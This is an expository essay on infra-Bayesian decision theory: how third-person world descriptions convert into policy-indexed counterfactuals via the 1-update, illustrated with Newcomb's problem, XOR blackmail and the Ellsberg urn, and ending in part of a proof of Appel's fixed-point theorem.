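# Whether third-person descriptions of policies can serve as counterfactuals about an agent's own choices

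## Two ways of describing an agent in its world

In decision theory, a counterfactual about an agent's own choice is a statement of what would happen if the agent chose a given option, whether or not it does. Anyone who compares two jobs or two chess moves relies on such statements. They are easy to construct when the agent is separate from what it acts on, as in chess, where the rules determine what follows each move. Constructing them is harder when the agent is part of the world it reasons about, because a full description of that world already includes what the agent will do.

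Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel have developed since 2020. It includes two kinds of description, one of a world with the agent inside it and one that takes the agent's choice as an input, and rules for converting each into the other. If the rules work, an agent could start from a description of the whole world and work out what would follow from each of its options. Whether an agent can actually do this is less clear than the mathematics suggests.

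### Histories and policies

Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella and then finds out whether it rains. Carrying the umbrella and leaving it at home are the agent's *actions*, and rain and sun are its *observations*. A *history* is one full sequence of actions and observations. For an agent that lives two days, "carry, rain, leave, sun" is one of 16 possible histories, since each day can go four ways. In the general theory, histories are infinite.

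A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible sequence of past actions and observations. "Carry on the first day, and on the second day carry only if it rained on the first" is a policy. It specifies what the agent would do after rain even if the first day is sunny. If we ignore situations that a policy's own first action rules out, there are eight policies for the two days, because each policy chooses between two actions for the first morning, for the morning after rain, and for the morning after sun. Each policy can produce four of the 16 histories, because the weather over the two days can turn out four ways and the policy determines the actions in each case. Over ten days there are 2 to the power 1,023 policies.

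In a March 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave a case for reasoning about whole policies, even though an agent only ever has one action in front of it. In the problem known as counterfactual mugging, a being that predicts the agent perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. An agent that has just seen heads and considers only its present action finds that paying loses $100 and gains nothing. Before the flip, however, a policy of paying on heads has an expected value of $499,950, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. One can still doubt that an agent should pay once the coin has landed, but the case shows that an outcome can depend on what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose, which a record of single actions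 leaves out.

Policies in this theory are deterministic. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the text that launched the framework, Diffractor (Appel's posting name) and Vanessa argue that using a randomising policy implicitly assumes a supply of random bits that nothing else in the world can read or tamper with. An agent inside the world may have no such supply. It can still toss a coin, but the coin is then part of the world. The agent chooses to toss it, observes how it lands and acts on the result. This allows for the coin to be biased or for an opponent to see it.

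### The third-person and the first-person description

A *third-person description*, written D, is a belief about whole worlds, including the agent's policy. In its simplest form, it is a belief about pairs of a policy and a history that the policy can produce. In the umbrella case, it might give probability 0.6 to "the agent always carries, and it rains on both days" and spread the remaining 0.4 over other pairs. D gives a probability that the agent carries an umbrella just as it gives a probability of rain, but it does not take a choice as input and return what would follow.

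A *first-person description*, written Θ, is a function that takes a policy and returns a belief about histories. For example, Θ(always carry) gives the chances of rain and sun for an agent with that policy. Θ does not specify how likely the agent is to adopt the policy. Kosoy and Appel call this function a belief function in their early posts.

Both descriptions can also be written step by step. A third-person description then consists of a belief about the world's starting state and a rule for how each state leads to the next, with the agent's action as one of the events in that process. The first-person description has a rule that takes the current state and an action and returns an observation and a new state. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, this format is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The whole-history versions leave out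 the time steps, which makes it easier to see where the agent's choice enters.

### Newcomb's problem

The two descriptions differ most visibly in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to the literature in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Beforehand, a perfect predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

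In dollars the sums are so lopsided that the arithmetic is hard to follow, so let the four combinations have these utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, which keep the same order:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 0.8 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In either column, taking both boxes is better by 0.1. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, relies on this comparison. The content of the opaque box is already fixed, so the probability *p* that it is full is the same for either action. Taking one box is then worth 0.8*p*, and taking both is worth 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.8*p* + 0.1, which is higher whatever *p* is. Under evidential decision theory, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility given that it picks that action. The predictor has filled the opaque box if the agent takes one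 box and left it empty if the agent takes both, so the agent takes one box and gets 0.8 rather than 0.1.

The two theories differ over which counterfactuals to use, and neither contains an arithmetical mistake. Causal decision theory needs to compare outcomes with those in the worlds where the predictor has erred, which are worth 0.9 and 0. A first-person description can leave those worlds out. In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, Brittany Gelb writes the problem as a function from policies to outcomes, in which the one-box policy leads with certainty to $1 million and the two-box policy with certainty to $1,000. She assigns no score to walking away with $1,001,000 because neither policy leads to that outcome. With the utilities above, and with π₁ for the one-box policy and π₂ for the two-box policy, Θ(π₁) is worth 0.8 and Θ(π₂) is worth 0.1, so the one-box policy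 is clearly better.

Choosing a policy is easy here because whoever defined Θ has already put the counterfactuals into it. A third-person description of the same situation might give probability 0.7 to the world "the policy is π₁ and the box is full" and 0.3 to the world "the policy is π₂ and the box is empty". Its expected utility is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.59. A bystander could use this figure to predict how well the agent will do, but it doesn't help the agent choose because it doesn't rank the policies. To choose, the agent must compare the value of π₁ with the value of π₂. It will adopt only one of them, so at least one of the values must describe something that never happens.

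### Conditioning on one's own policy

There is an obvious way to get the missing values out of D. Take the event "my policy is π", throw away every world in which it is false, and scale up what is left until the probabilities add to 1. This is ordinary conditioning, and it gives each history *h* the probability

P(*h* given π) = D(π and *h*) / D(π).

For the description with weights 0.7 and 0.3, conditioning on π₁ leaves only the world with the full box, worth 0.8, and conditioning on π₂ leaves only the world with the empty box, worth 0.1. Gelb's function gives the same values. The weights rightly don't affect these values, because the probability that the agent takes one box doesn't change what it would get by doing so.

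Conditioning on a policy is close to evidential decision theory but not identical to it, and the difference can cost money. Gelb works through a problem called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. An owner who has received the letter and conditions on the act of paying concludes that the house is sound, and pays. Conditioning on the policy instead favors ignoring the letter. An owner who pays such letters receives one whenever there are no termites, and loses on average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1 million, or $10,990. An owner who ignores them loses on average 0.01 × $1 million, or $10,000. The comparison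 of policies shows that paying does nothing to prevent or remove termites.

Conditioning fails, however, when D(π) is zero, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Suppose D gives probability 1 to the world in which the agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. D then doesn't determine what the agent would have received by taking one box. Two first-person descriptions, one in which π₁ leads to a full box and one in which it leads to an empty box, fit D equally well, because they differ only about a policy to which D gives probability zero. But the agent's choice depends on which description it uses. If it assumes that the opaque box taken alone would be empty, it compares 0 with 0.1, takes both boxes, and gets 0.1. D is then accurate, and no later observation will correct the assumption that led to the low payoff. If the agent assumes that the opaque box taken alone would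 be full, it takes only that box, and D is false. A rule could be added to fill such gaps, but the rule, rather than D, would then supply the counterfactual.

An agent that can foresee the result of its own deliberation gives probability zero to every policy except the one it will choose. When histories are infinite, zero probabilities are unavoidable for any agent with at least two actions, because there are uncountably many policies and a probability distribution can give positive probability to only countably many of them. The formula therefore divides by zero for nearly every policy. Tiny positive probabilities avoid the division by zero but cause other problems, such as the cosmic ray problem, in which an action looks terrible only because the agent would hardly ever take it except through a malfunction.

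### Credal sets and the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism drops the assumption that a belief must be a single probability distribution. A belief can instead be a *credal set*, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. *Convex* means any mixture of two members is also a member, and *closed* means the set includes its boundary. The idea is much older than infra-Bayesianism. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025), a paper on updating such sets, cites Levi (1980) and Walley (2000) for it.

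*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2024), a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, introduces credal sets through the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People name a price for a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn is red, and for the same bet on black. They usually give red and black the same price within each urn, but pay less for either bet on the unknown urn. No single probability of drawing red from that urn can produce those prices. If the probability is *q*, the bet on red is worth 100*q* dollars and the bet on black is worth 100(1 − *q*), which add up to $100, so they cannot both be worth less than $50.

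A credal set can produce these preferences. Let *q*, the probability of drawing red, lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 for the unknown urn, and value each bet by its *worst-case expectation*, the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it. The worst case is *q* = 0.3 for the bet on red and *q* = 0.7 for the bet on black, so each bet is worth $30. For the urn with known contents, the set contains only *q* = 0.5, so each bet is worth $50. The rule is to choose the option with the highest worst-case expectation. Under this rule, requiring credal sets to be closed and convex loses nothing, because a mixture of two distributions never has a lower expectation than the worse of the two, and so adding all the mixtures changes no worst case.

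The fact that people price bets this way does not prove that they should. Kosoy and Appel defend the worst-case rule, which can seem merely pessimistic, by pointing to what it guarantees. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the worst-case value and may well be higher. Diffractor and Vanessa call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution "Murphy". Kosoy adds in her thesis that this opponent is only a mathematical way of representing caution about uncertainty that the agent cannot quantify.

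Such sets are particularly useful to an agent smaller than its world. Suppose the world produces an endless string of bits, and the agent has worked out only that every other bit is 0. The set of all distributions under which those bits are certainly 0 expresses exactly this knowledge. The remaining bits may follow a pattern too complicated for the agent, or anything else, to compute. Averaging the set into a single distribution would defeat the purpose, as Kosoy pointed out on AXRP, because the average assigns definite probabilities to the remaining bits as well. An agent that can work only with fairly simple distributions, and insists on a single one, is in effect assuming that the world is simple.

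The agent's own behaviour belongs to the part of the world that is hard to forecast. Kosoy gave two reasons for this in the same interview. The first is that an agent has to handle many hypotheses at once, so each must be simpler than the agent and therefore too small to contain it. This argument is easy to overrate, since a program can contain a compressed copy of its own text. The second is that an agent that hears a forecast of its own action may do the opposite, which more memory would not prevent.

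### Where the framework came from, and the question it raises

Kosoy and Appel published their introduction in August 2020, after about five months of joint work. According to it, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel fleshed out the proofs and wrote the text. Kosoy told AXRP that the main novelty was connecting reinforcement learning with imprecise probability, the field that studies credal sets, which already had uses in mathematical economics. The two also generalised credal sets. According to *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in the online mathematics encyclopedia nLab, infradistributions generalise credal sets, which in turn generalise probability distributions. The 2020 posts now carry a note recommending a newer introduction, Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, because the posts' notation is out of date.

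The plan included predictors from the beginning. Kosoy argues that an agent cannot predict something that predicts it, because this would lead to the same paradox as before, and that Newcomb's problem is therefore a special case of living in a world too complicated to describe in full. A credal set suits that case because it can contain, for every policy, a distribution under which the agent certainly has that policy. Conditioning on any policy is then possible for at least one distribution in the set. But a credal set may instead consist entirely of distributions that give π₁ a probability of zero, or of one in a thousand, and nothing said so far settles what such a set implies about taking one box.

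In April 2021 Appel published a theorem that the two kinds of description match exactly when D is a fixed point, meaning that turning D into a first-person description and back again returns D. He concluded from this that such a D amounts to a system of counterfactuals. Whether he was right depends on whether such a D, which describes the whole world including the agent, specifies what would happen under each policy the agent might adopt, including all those it never will. A further question is how much information such a D can still contain about which policy the agent will choose.

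## How conditioning works when beliefs are sets of distributions

Ordinary conditioning ends by rescaling the probabilities inside the event so that they add to 1. The distributions in a credal set may disagree about how likely the event was, so each needs its own scaling factor. If the agent conditions each one separately, a distribution that gave the event a probability of one in a million influences the worst case as much as one that gave it 90%, because rescaling removes the evidence against the first distribution. Kosoy and Appel keep that evidence by not rescaling, which requires something slightly more general than a probability distribution.

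### Measures with guaranteed utility

Ordinary Bayesian reasoning can also do without rescaling. Suppose two hypotheses have equal prior probability. The first gives an event A probability 0.2, and gives a further event B probability 0.9 if A happens. The second gives 0.8 and 0.3. Once A has happened, the textbook method changes the weights of the hypotheses to 0.2 and 0.8, so the probability of B is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.42. The agent could instead leave the weights alone and keep only the part of each hypothesis in which A happens. The two parts then give B 0.18 and 0.24, which average 0.21. Dividing by 0.5, the average probability of A, gives 0.42 again. This factor of 0.5 is the same for every event and every expected utility, so it never changes which option is best.

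A distribution cut down in this way is a *measure*: it assigns non-negative amounts that need not add to 1. When the agent reasons about worst cases, it must also keep track of the utility it attached to the part it cut away. An *a-measure* (short for affine measure) therefore has two components. It is a pair (m, b), in which m is a measure over the possibilities and b is a non-negative amount of guaranteed utility. If f is a utility function and m(f) is the sum of its values weighted by m, the a-measure gives f the value m(f) + b. A probability distribution μ is the a-measure (μ, 0). For a set D of a-measures, the expectation is the worst case:

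D(f) = the minimum of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in D.

(For infinite sets, "minimum" here means the greatest lower bound, which the set may approach without reaching.)

Two different sets can give the same minimum for every utility function. An agent that uses one will then make the same decisions as an agent that uses the other, so the theory treats them as one description. This suggests a second way of looking at D, as a rule that takes a utility function and returns a number. Mathematicians call such a rule a functional. An infradistribution is a functional that meets the following conditions, stated here for utilities between 0 and 1:

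- It is monotone. If f is at least as high as f′ everywhere, then D(f) is at least D(f′).
- It is concave. The value of a mixture of two utility functions is at least the same mixture of their values.
- It is Lipschitz. If two utility functions never differ by more than ε, their values differ by at most a fixed multiple of ε.
- It is normalised. D(0) = 0 and D(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for the utility functions with those constant values.

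One more condition matters only for spaces that are not compact. An *inframeasure* need not be normalised, and updating generally produces inframeasures. The set and the functional carry the same information. The set can be recovered from the functional as all the a-measures for which m(f) + b is at least D(f) for all f. This is an instance of Legendre–Fenchel duality from convex analysis, and it means a proof can use whichever form is shorter.

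Expectations are linear for probability distributions but only concave for infradistributions. In the Ellsberg example, the bets on red and on black from the unknown urn were worth only $30 each, but a combination of half of each bet is worth $50 because it pays $50 whatever the colour. For the same reason, as Kosoy points out, an agent with a credal set can sometimes do strictly better in the worst case by randomising than by taking any single option, which is never possible for an agent with one probability distribution.

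### Total uncertainty and contradiction

Enlarging a set of a-measures can only lower its worst case, and shrinking it can only raise it. The largest credal set over a space contains every distribution. This is total uncertainty, written ⊤, and its expectation is

⊤(f) = the lowest value that f takes anywhere,

because one of the distributions puts all its probability on the worst point. Total uncertainty about tomorrow's weather therefore values a picnic as if it will rain. A 50–50 forecast would value it halfway between rain and sun.

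The other extreme is the empty set, which remains when an agent's information is contradictory. The greatest lower bound of an empty set of numbers is infinity, because every number is trivially a lower bound. If the theory allows utilities of any size, the contradiction value ⊥ therefore gives every f the value ∞. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, ⊥(f) = 1 for every f. The corresponding a-measure is (0, 1), the zero measure with a guaranteed utility of 1. In both versions ⊥ fails the normalisation condition, because it gives even the worst possible utility function the highest value.

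The theory gives an impossible case the highest possible value, 1, because of how it combines alternatives. An agent that doesn't know which of two descriptions holds, and has no probabilities for them, takes the lower of their two values. Adding an impossible alternative should change nothing, and only a value of 1 ensures this, because the lower of D(f) and 1 is always D(f). If impossible cases were worth 0, a single contradictory alternative would reduce the value of every option to 0 and leave the agent unable to choose. For a Bayesian, the value of an impossible case makes no difference, because the case has weight zero in the average.

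### The raw update

Let L be a function that equals 1 inside an event and 0 outside it, and let g be a utility function for what lies outside. The *raw update* of D on L is

u(D)(f) = D(Lf + (1 − L)g).

To value f after learning that the event happened, the agent uses its original description to evaluate a utility function that equals f inside the event and g outside it. L can also take values between 0 and 1, for example when several temperatures could have produced a thermometer reading, each with a different probability.

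The value of Lf + (1 − L)g under a single a-measure (m, b) is the part of m inside the event applied to f, plus the part outside it applied to g, plus b. The last two terms don't depend on f, so the update keeps the part of m inside the event and adds the value of g on the rest to the guaranteed utility b. By substitution, updating on L and then on L′ with the same g gives D(LL′f + (1 − LL′)g), which is a single update on both events together, so the order of the updates doesn't matter.

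With only one distribution in the set, g adds the same constant to every option and never affects a choice. With several distributions the constant differs from one to another, so g helps determine which of them is the worst case. Two constant functions are natural candidates, g = 0 and g = 1. Let a credal set contain two distributions and their mixtures, and let the agent choose between options A and B after learning that the event happened:

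| | Probability of the event | Utility of A given the event | Utility of B given the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ₁ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| μ₂ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

B is much better than A under μ₂, which gave the event a high probability, but A is slightly better under μ₁, which gave it a low probability. With g = 0, A is worth 0.12 under μ₁ and 0.16 under μ₂, and B is worth 0.10 under μ₁ and 0.56 under μ₂. The worst cases are 0.12 for A and 0.10 for B, so the agent chooses A. Both worst cases come from μ₁, even though it predicted the event less well, because the low probability it gave the event makes its values low. Rescaling afterwards doesn't change the choice, because it divides both worst cases by the same number.

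With g = 1, outcomes outside the event count as utility 1, which adds 0.8 to expected utility under μ₁ and 0.2 under μ₂. A is now worth 0.92 under μ₁ and 0.36 under μ₂, while B is worth 0.90 and 0.76. Both actions do worst under μ₂, and the agent chooses B because its worst case is higher.

We can see why by measuring how far each value falls short of 1. With g = 1, the shortfall under a distribution is the probability of the event times the shortfall given the event, and the worst case is the largest such product. A distribution that gave the event a low probability can have only a small shortfall, but it still sets the worst case if the other shortfalls are smaller. If an option's value given the event were 0.95 under μ₂ and 0.1 under μ₁, its overall values would be 0.96 and 0.82, and the agent would evaluate it by μ₁. This seems right, because μ₁ has the larger expected shortfall even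 though it gave the event a lower probability.

### Why the maximum is the natural choice

The update with g = 1 is called the *1-update*. So far the case for it is that it handled one example better than g = 0 did. A short proof by Appel connects it with ⊥. Consider a rule K that takes each possibility x and returns a description. If x lies inside the event, K(x) is certainty that x is the case. If x lies outside, K(x) is ⊥, because the agent has learned that x is impossible. Applying K to a whole description D means valuing f at each point according to K and then taking the expectation under D:

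K(D)(f) = D(the function that takes x to K(x)(f)).

**Proposition 1.** Applying K to D gives the same result as the 1-update of D on the event.

*Proof.* If x is inside the event, K(x)(f) = f(x), since the expectation of f under certainty about x is its value at x. If x is outside, K(x)(f) = ⊥(f) = 1. As a function of x, K(x)(f) is therefore f inside the event and 1 outside it, which is Lf + (1 − L). So K(D)(f) = D(Lf + (1 − L)), which is the raw update with g = 1. This holds for every f, and an inframeasure is determined by its expectations, so K(D) equals the raw update.

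In 2020 Kosoy and Appel had stipulated a similar device, an imaginary observation called Nirvana that ends the history with infinite reward. They used it to keep the worst case from being a world where a predictor had mispredicted the agent. The proposition derives the same device from two simpler ideas, that excluded possibilities are contradictions and that a contradiction has the value of a worst case over an empty set. It doesn't show that an agent *should* treat the policies it rejects as contradictions, since that depends on what the agent is conditioning on.

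Infradistributions take expectations of continuous utility functions, but the 1-update uses a function that equals f inside an event and 1 outside it, which usually jumps at the boundary. Appel handles this by extending the expectations to functions that jump upward as one leaves a closed set (one that contains its limit points). The event "my policy is π" is closed, so the 1-update on a policy is well defined even when there are uncountably many policies.

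### Why the agent does not rescale each update

The agent could turn an updated inframeasure back into an infradistribution by subtracting u(D)(0) from every value and dividing by u(D)(1) − u(D)(0). For a credal set and the 1-update, the divisor is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives the event; with g = 0 it would be the lowest. Different policies will usually have different divisors, which causes trouble when the agent updates on each policy in turn and then tries to recombine the results.

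Putting them together means taking the lowest of the updated values, since the agent has no probabilities for its own policies. (This is part of an operation called the semidirect product.) Here is a description that survives the round trip. There are two policies, each leading to one history, with utilities f₁ and f₂, and

D(f) = the lower of 0.5f₁ + 0.5 and f₂.

D consists of two a-measures. One has half a unit of measure on the first history and a guaranteed utility of 0.5, and the other has a full unit on the second history and no guaranteed utility. D(0) is 0 and D(1) is 1, so D is an infradistribution, though it isn't a credal set. Updating on the first policy sets f₂ to 1, which leaves 0.5f₁ + 0.5. Updating on the second sets f₁ to 1, which leaves f₂. The minimum of the two results is D.

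If we rescale first, 0.5f₁ + 0.5 becomes f₁ and f₂ stays the same, so recombining them gives the lower of f₁ and f₂, which differs from D. With f₁ = 0.2 and f₂ = 0.9, D gives 0.6 and the recombined version gives 0.2. Rescaling has removed the guaranteed utility from one part but not the other, and the removed amount can't be recovered from the rescaled parts. Raw updates shrink the numbers each time, which is inconvenient in a computation, but the agent can fix this at the end by applying the same scale and shift to everything.

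Leaving out the rescaling also avoids the division by zero that made ordinary conditioning fail in Newcomb's problem. If every distribution in D gives a policy probability zero, the 1-update on that policy is ⊥, which has the value 1 for every f. Rescaling it would mean dividing by 1 − 1, but the raw update is well defined. The agent therefore has a value for every policy, though for a policy that D excludes, the value contains no information about what the policy would lead to.

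### The version with infinite utility

When utilities can be any size, ⊥ is infinite, so the update that sends excluded possibilities to ⊥ uses g = ∞. Any a-measure with some measure outside the event then has infinite value and can never be the worst case, so only a-measures that lie wholly inside the event remain.

The Ellsberg urn shows how much harsher the infinite update is. Suppose the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent updates on red. If the utility after red is f, the 1-update gives 0.7f + 0.3. The worst case is the distribution with the highest probability of red, which guarantees 0.3. In the infinite version, every distribution in the set gives black some probability, so all of them drop out and the result is ⊥. If the interval extends up to 0.999, the 1-update gives 0.999f + 0.001, which is nearly f, but the infinite update still returns infinity. The two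 versions agree only when the interval reaches 1, where both give f.

The infinite version therefore depends entirely on whether some distribution assigns the event probability 1. An agent can hardly ever establish this from data, and a rounding error in its description of the world could turn an ordinary value into an infinite one. Under the bounded 1-update, a small error causes only a small change. Most of the theory's main theorems hold for both versions, but the 1-update looks much safer for an agent that has to act on imperfect descriptions.

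### Observations and policies need different values outside the event

After an agent sees a coin land heads, should it still count the utility it would have received after tails? Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land and then calls heads or tails. The game has two possible sets of rules, and the agent has no probabilities for them. Under the first, it gets 1 for calling the side that landed and 0 otherwise. Under the second, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it calls, and after heads it gets 1 for calling tails and 0 for calling heads.

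Before the toss, the best deterministic policy is to always call tails, which is worth 0.5 under the first rules and 0.75 under the second. Calling the side that landed is worth 1 and 0.25, so its worst case is 0.25. If the coin lands heads and the agent ignores the tails branch, both calls have a worst case of 0, and it has no reason to keep to its policy. If it instead lets g be the utility that its policy earns after tails, that branch contributes a guaranteed utility of 0.5 under the first rules and 0.25 under the second. Calling heads is then worth 1 and 0.25, and calling tails is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The worst cases are 0.25 for heads and 0.5 for tails, the same as before the toss.

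In general, if two policies differ only inside the event, and g is the utility they both yield outside it, then Lf + (1 − L)g is the utility function the agent evaluated at the start. The updated value therefore equals the original value and the ranking can't change, a property called *dynamic consistency*. The agent's guarantee of 0.5 held only for the policy as a whole, and it falls to 0.25 if the agent calls heads after all. This answers the objection that the tails branch is gone and that an earlier self has no authority over the present one.

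Setting g to its maximum of 1 when updating on an observation would be a serious mistake. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds the agent stranded in a desert and will take it to town only if he predicts that it will pay him afterward. Suppose his predictions are right 99% of the time, and the agent's utility is 0 for dying, 0.4 for surviving and paying, and 0.5 for surviving without paying. If the agent updates on having been rescued and counts death at its real utility of 0, paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4, or 0.396, and refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. With g = 1, death would count as the best possible outcome, so paying would be worth 0.406 and refusing 0.995, because refusing makes death so likely. Conditioning each policy separately and rescaling also fails here, because it compares 0.4 with 0.5 and ignores how rarely a refuser is rescued.

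When the agent updates on its own policy, by contrast, g should not be its real utility f. If it were, updating on "my policy is π" would give D(Lf + (1 − L)f), which is D(f) for every π. In the Newcomb example with weights 0.7 and 0.3, one-boxing and two-boxing would both be worth 0.59, the bystander's forecast, and the agent would have no basis for choosing. A policy covers what the agent does after heads and after tails, so its evaluation should include both branches, but not what would happen under a rival policy. When the agent asks what follows from π, worlds with another policy are contradictions in the sense of Proposition 1, and the 1-update values them as contradictions.

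Suppose D contains one distribution that assigns probability 1 to one-boxing and a full box, and another that assigns probability 1 to two-boxing and an empty box. The 1-update on one-boxing then gives values of 0.8 and 1, and the lower value, 0.8, is what one-boxing should be worth. For two-boxing the values are 1 and 0.1, and the lower is 0.1. But if no distribution in D gives one-boxing a probability above one in a thousand, the updated value of one-boxing is at least 0.999, even if the opaque box is sure to be empty. An agent that maximises this value therefore has a strong incentive to one-box, although its own description gives one-boxing almost no probability.

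## The fixed-point condition and its proof

In Appel's theorem, a third-person description D is an infradistribution over pairs of a policy π and a history that π can produce. The pair has to include the whole policy because two policies can produce the same history. "Always carry" and "carry on the first day, and on the second only if it rained" both produce "carry, rain, carry, rain", but a predictor that knows the agent's policy could treat the two differently.

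### Translating in both directions

To get from D to Θ, the agent 1-updates D on "the policy is π" and then keeps only the history. To write this as a formula, let f be a utility function on pairs, and let f_π be the function that equals f at every pair whose policy is π and equals 1 at every other pair. If U is a utility function that depends on the history alone, then

Θ(π)(U) = D(U_π).

In the theorem's notation, u_π(D) is the update and pr (for *projection*) drops the policy and keeps the history, so Θ(π) = pr(u_π(D)).

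The way back uses an operation that combines a description of one thing with a rule for what follows from it. In ordinary probability, someone who knows how incomes are distributed, and how likely each house size is at each income, can multiply the two to get a joint distribution of incomes and house sizes. The *semidirect product* does this for infradistributions. If ψ describes x, and K is a rule that takes each x to a description of y, then

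(ψ ⋉ K)(f) = ψ(the function that takes x to K(x)(f(x, ·))).

Here f(x, ·) is f with its first argument fixed at x. For each x, K(x) assigns a value to f(x, ·), and ψ then evaluates these values as a function of x. When ψ and all the K(x) are credal sets, this amounts to considering every joint distribution built by picking a distribution from ψ and then, for each x, one from K(x).

To turn Θ into a third-person description, Appel combines it with total uncertainty over policies, so D = ⊤ ⋉ Θ. The expectation under total uncertainty is the lowest value anywhere, so this simplifies to

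D(f) = the minimum over all policies π of Θ(π)(f(π, ·)).

Under total uncertainty, updating on a policy π returns Θ(π)(U) because, for each policy, total uncertainty includes a distribution that is certain of that policy. An agent usually has some idea of what it will do, but representing this with probabilities would generally make the result too high. If the agent gave π a weight of w, updating on π would return w × Θ(π)(U) + (1 − w), which is higher than Θ(π)(U) unless w is 1 or Θ(π)(U) is already 1. In the Newcomb example, equal weights would turn the values 0.8 and 0.1 into 0.9 and 0.55.

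### Conditions on a first-person description

Some functions from policies to descriptions of histories are too irregular for these translations. Appel's theorem covers functions that meet five conditions:

- *Uniform Lipschitz bound.* Every Θ(π) meets the Lipschitz condition for infradistributions, and the same multiple of ε works for every policy.
- *Lower semicontinuity.* If a sequence of policies approaches π, the values of those policies cannot settle below the value of π.
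- *Normalisation.* The lowest value that any Θ(π) gives to the constant utility 0 is 0, and the lowest that any gives to the constant utility 1 is 1.
- *Sensible supports.* The value Θ(π)(U) doesn't depend on the utility of histories that π cannot produce.
- *Agreement on the maximum.* Every Θ(π) gives the same value to the function that has the maximum utility everywhere.

Normalisation applies to the lowest value across policies, so a single Θ(π) can include some guaranteed utility left over from a raw update. Θ(π) can also be ⊥, which marks π as impossible, as long as it isn't ⊥ for every policy.

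When utilities lie between 0 and 1, requiring agreement on the maximum adds no restriction. No value can exceed 1, and normalisation sets the lowest value of the constant 1 to 1, so every Θ(π) must give that constant a value of exactly 1. The condition is a real restriction when infinite utility is allowed. Appel introduced it with the theorem and wrote that its interpretation was unclear, but its purpose can be seen in the translation. Updating on π gives every other policy the maximum utility, and the translation works only if those policies then drop out of the minimum. If some Θ(π′) gave infinite utility a value of only 5, Θ(π′) could become the worst case when the agent evaluates π.

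### The equation

Suppose we start from D, extract Θ, and build a third-person description from Θ. Call the result R(D), for round trip. Substituting one translation into the other gives

R(D)(f) = the minimum over all policies π of D(f_π).

The fixed-point condition is that R(D) = D. In the theorem's notation it reads

D = ⊤ ⋉ (λπ. pr(u_π(D))),

where "λπ." introduces a rule that takes π to whatever comes after the dot.

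One of the two inequalities in this equation holds for every D. Since f_π only replaces some of f's values with 1, it is at least as high as f everywhere. By monotonicity, D(f_π) is at least D(f), so the round trip never lowers a value. D is a fixed point if the round trip also raises none. This means that for every f, a single policy must account for the worst case, or come arbitrarily close to it, even when the agent counts the worlds of all other policies as perfect.

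We can try this on Newcomb's problem with the same utilities as before. Let D be the credal set generated by two certainties, one that the agent takes one box and it is full, and one that the agent takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty. If f₁ and f₂ are the utilities of those two worlds, then D(f) is the lower of f₁ and f₂. Here f₁ = 0.8 and f₂ = 0.1, so D(f) = 0.1. The 1-updates on the two policies give 0.8 and 0.1, so the round trip also returns 0.1. For any f₁ and f₂ between 0 and 1, each update keeps one of them and replaces the other with 1, so the minimum of the two updated values is the lower of f₁ and f₂, and D is a fixed point.

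Now let D be a single distribution that gives each of the same two worlds a probability of one half. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.45. Updating on one-boxing gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5, or 0.9, and updating on two-boxing gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. The round trip returns the lower value, 0.55, instead of 0.45, so this D fails. Both descriptions link one-boxing to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one. They differ in that the credal set has no opinion about which policy the agent will choose, while the single distribution has one. (Which credal sets pass in general depends on whether they contain enough distributions that are certain of a policy.)

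### The theorem and the main part of its proof

**Theorem 2** (Appel, 2021), restricted to the two formats used so far:

(a) If Θ meets the five conditions, then D = ⊤ ⋉ Θ is an infradistribution that satisfies the fixed-point equation, and converting D back returns Θ.

(b) If an infradistribution D satisfies the fixed-point equation, then the Θ extracted from it meets the five conditions, and converting Θ back returns D.

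So there is exactly one solution of the equation for each admissible first-person description. Here is the proof for utilities between 0 and 1.

*Converting Θ to D and back returns Θ.* For any policy π and any utility function U on histories, the value that comes back for π is D(U_π). By the definition of D, this is the minimum over all policies π′ of Θ(π′) applied to U_π. If π′ differs from π, then U_π is 1 on every history paired with π′, so the result is Θ(π′)(1) = 1. If π′ is π, then U_π is U, so the result is Θ(π)(U), which is at most 1. The minimum is therefore Θ(π)(U).

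*Every D built from a Θ satisfies the equation.* By the same argument, D(f_π) = Θ(π)(f(π, ·)) for every f. Taking the minimum over π on both sides gives R(D)(f) on the left and D(f) on the right.

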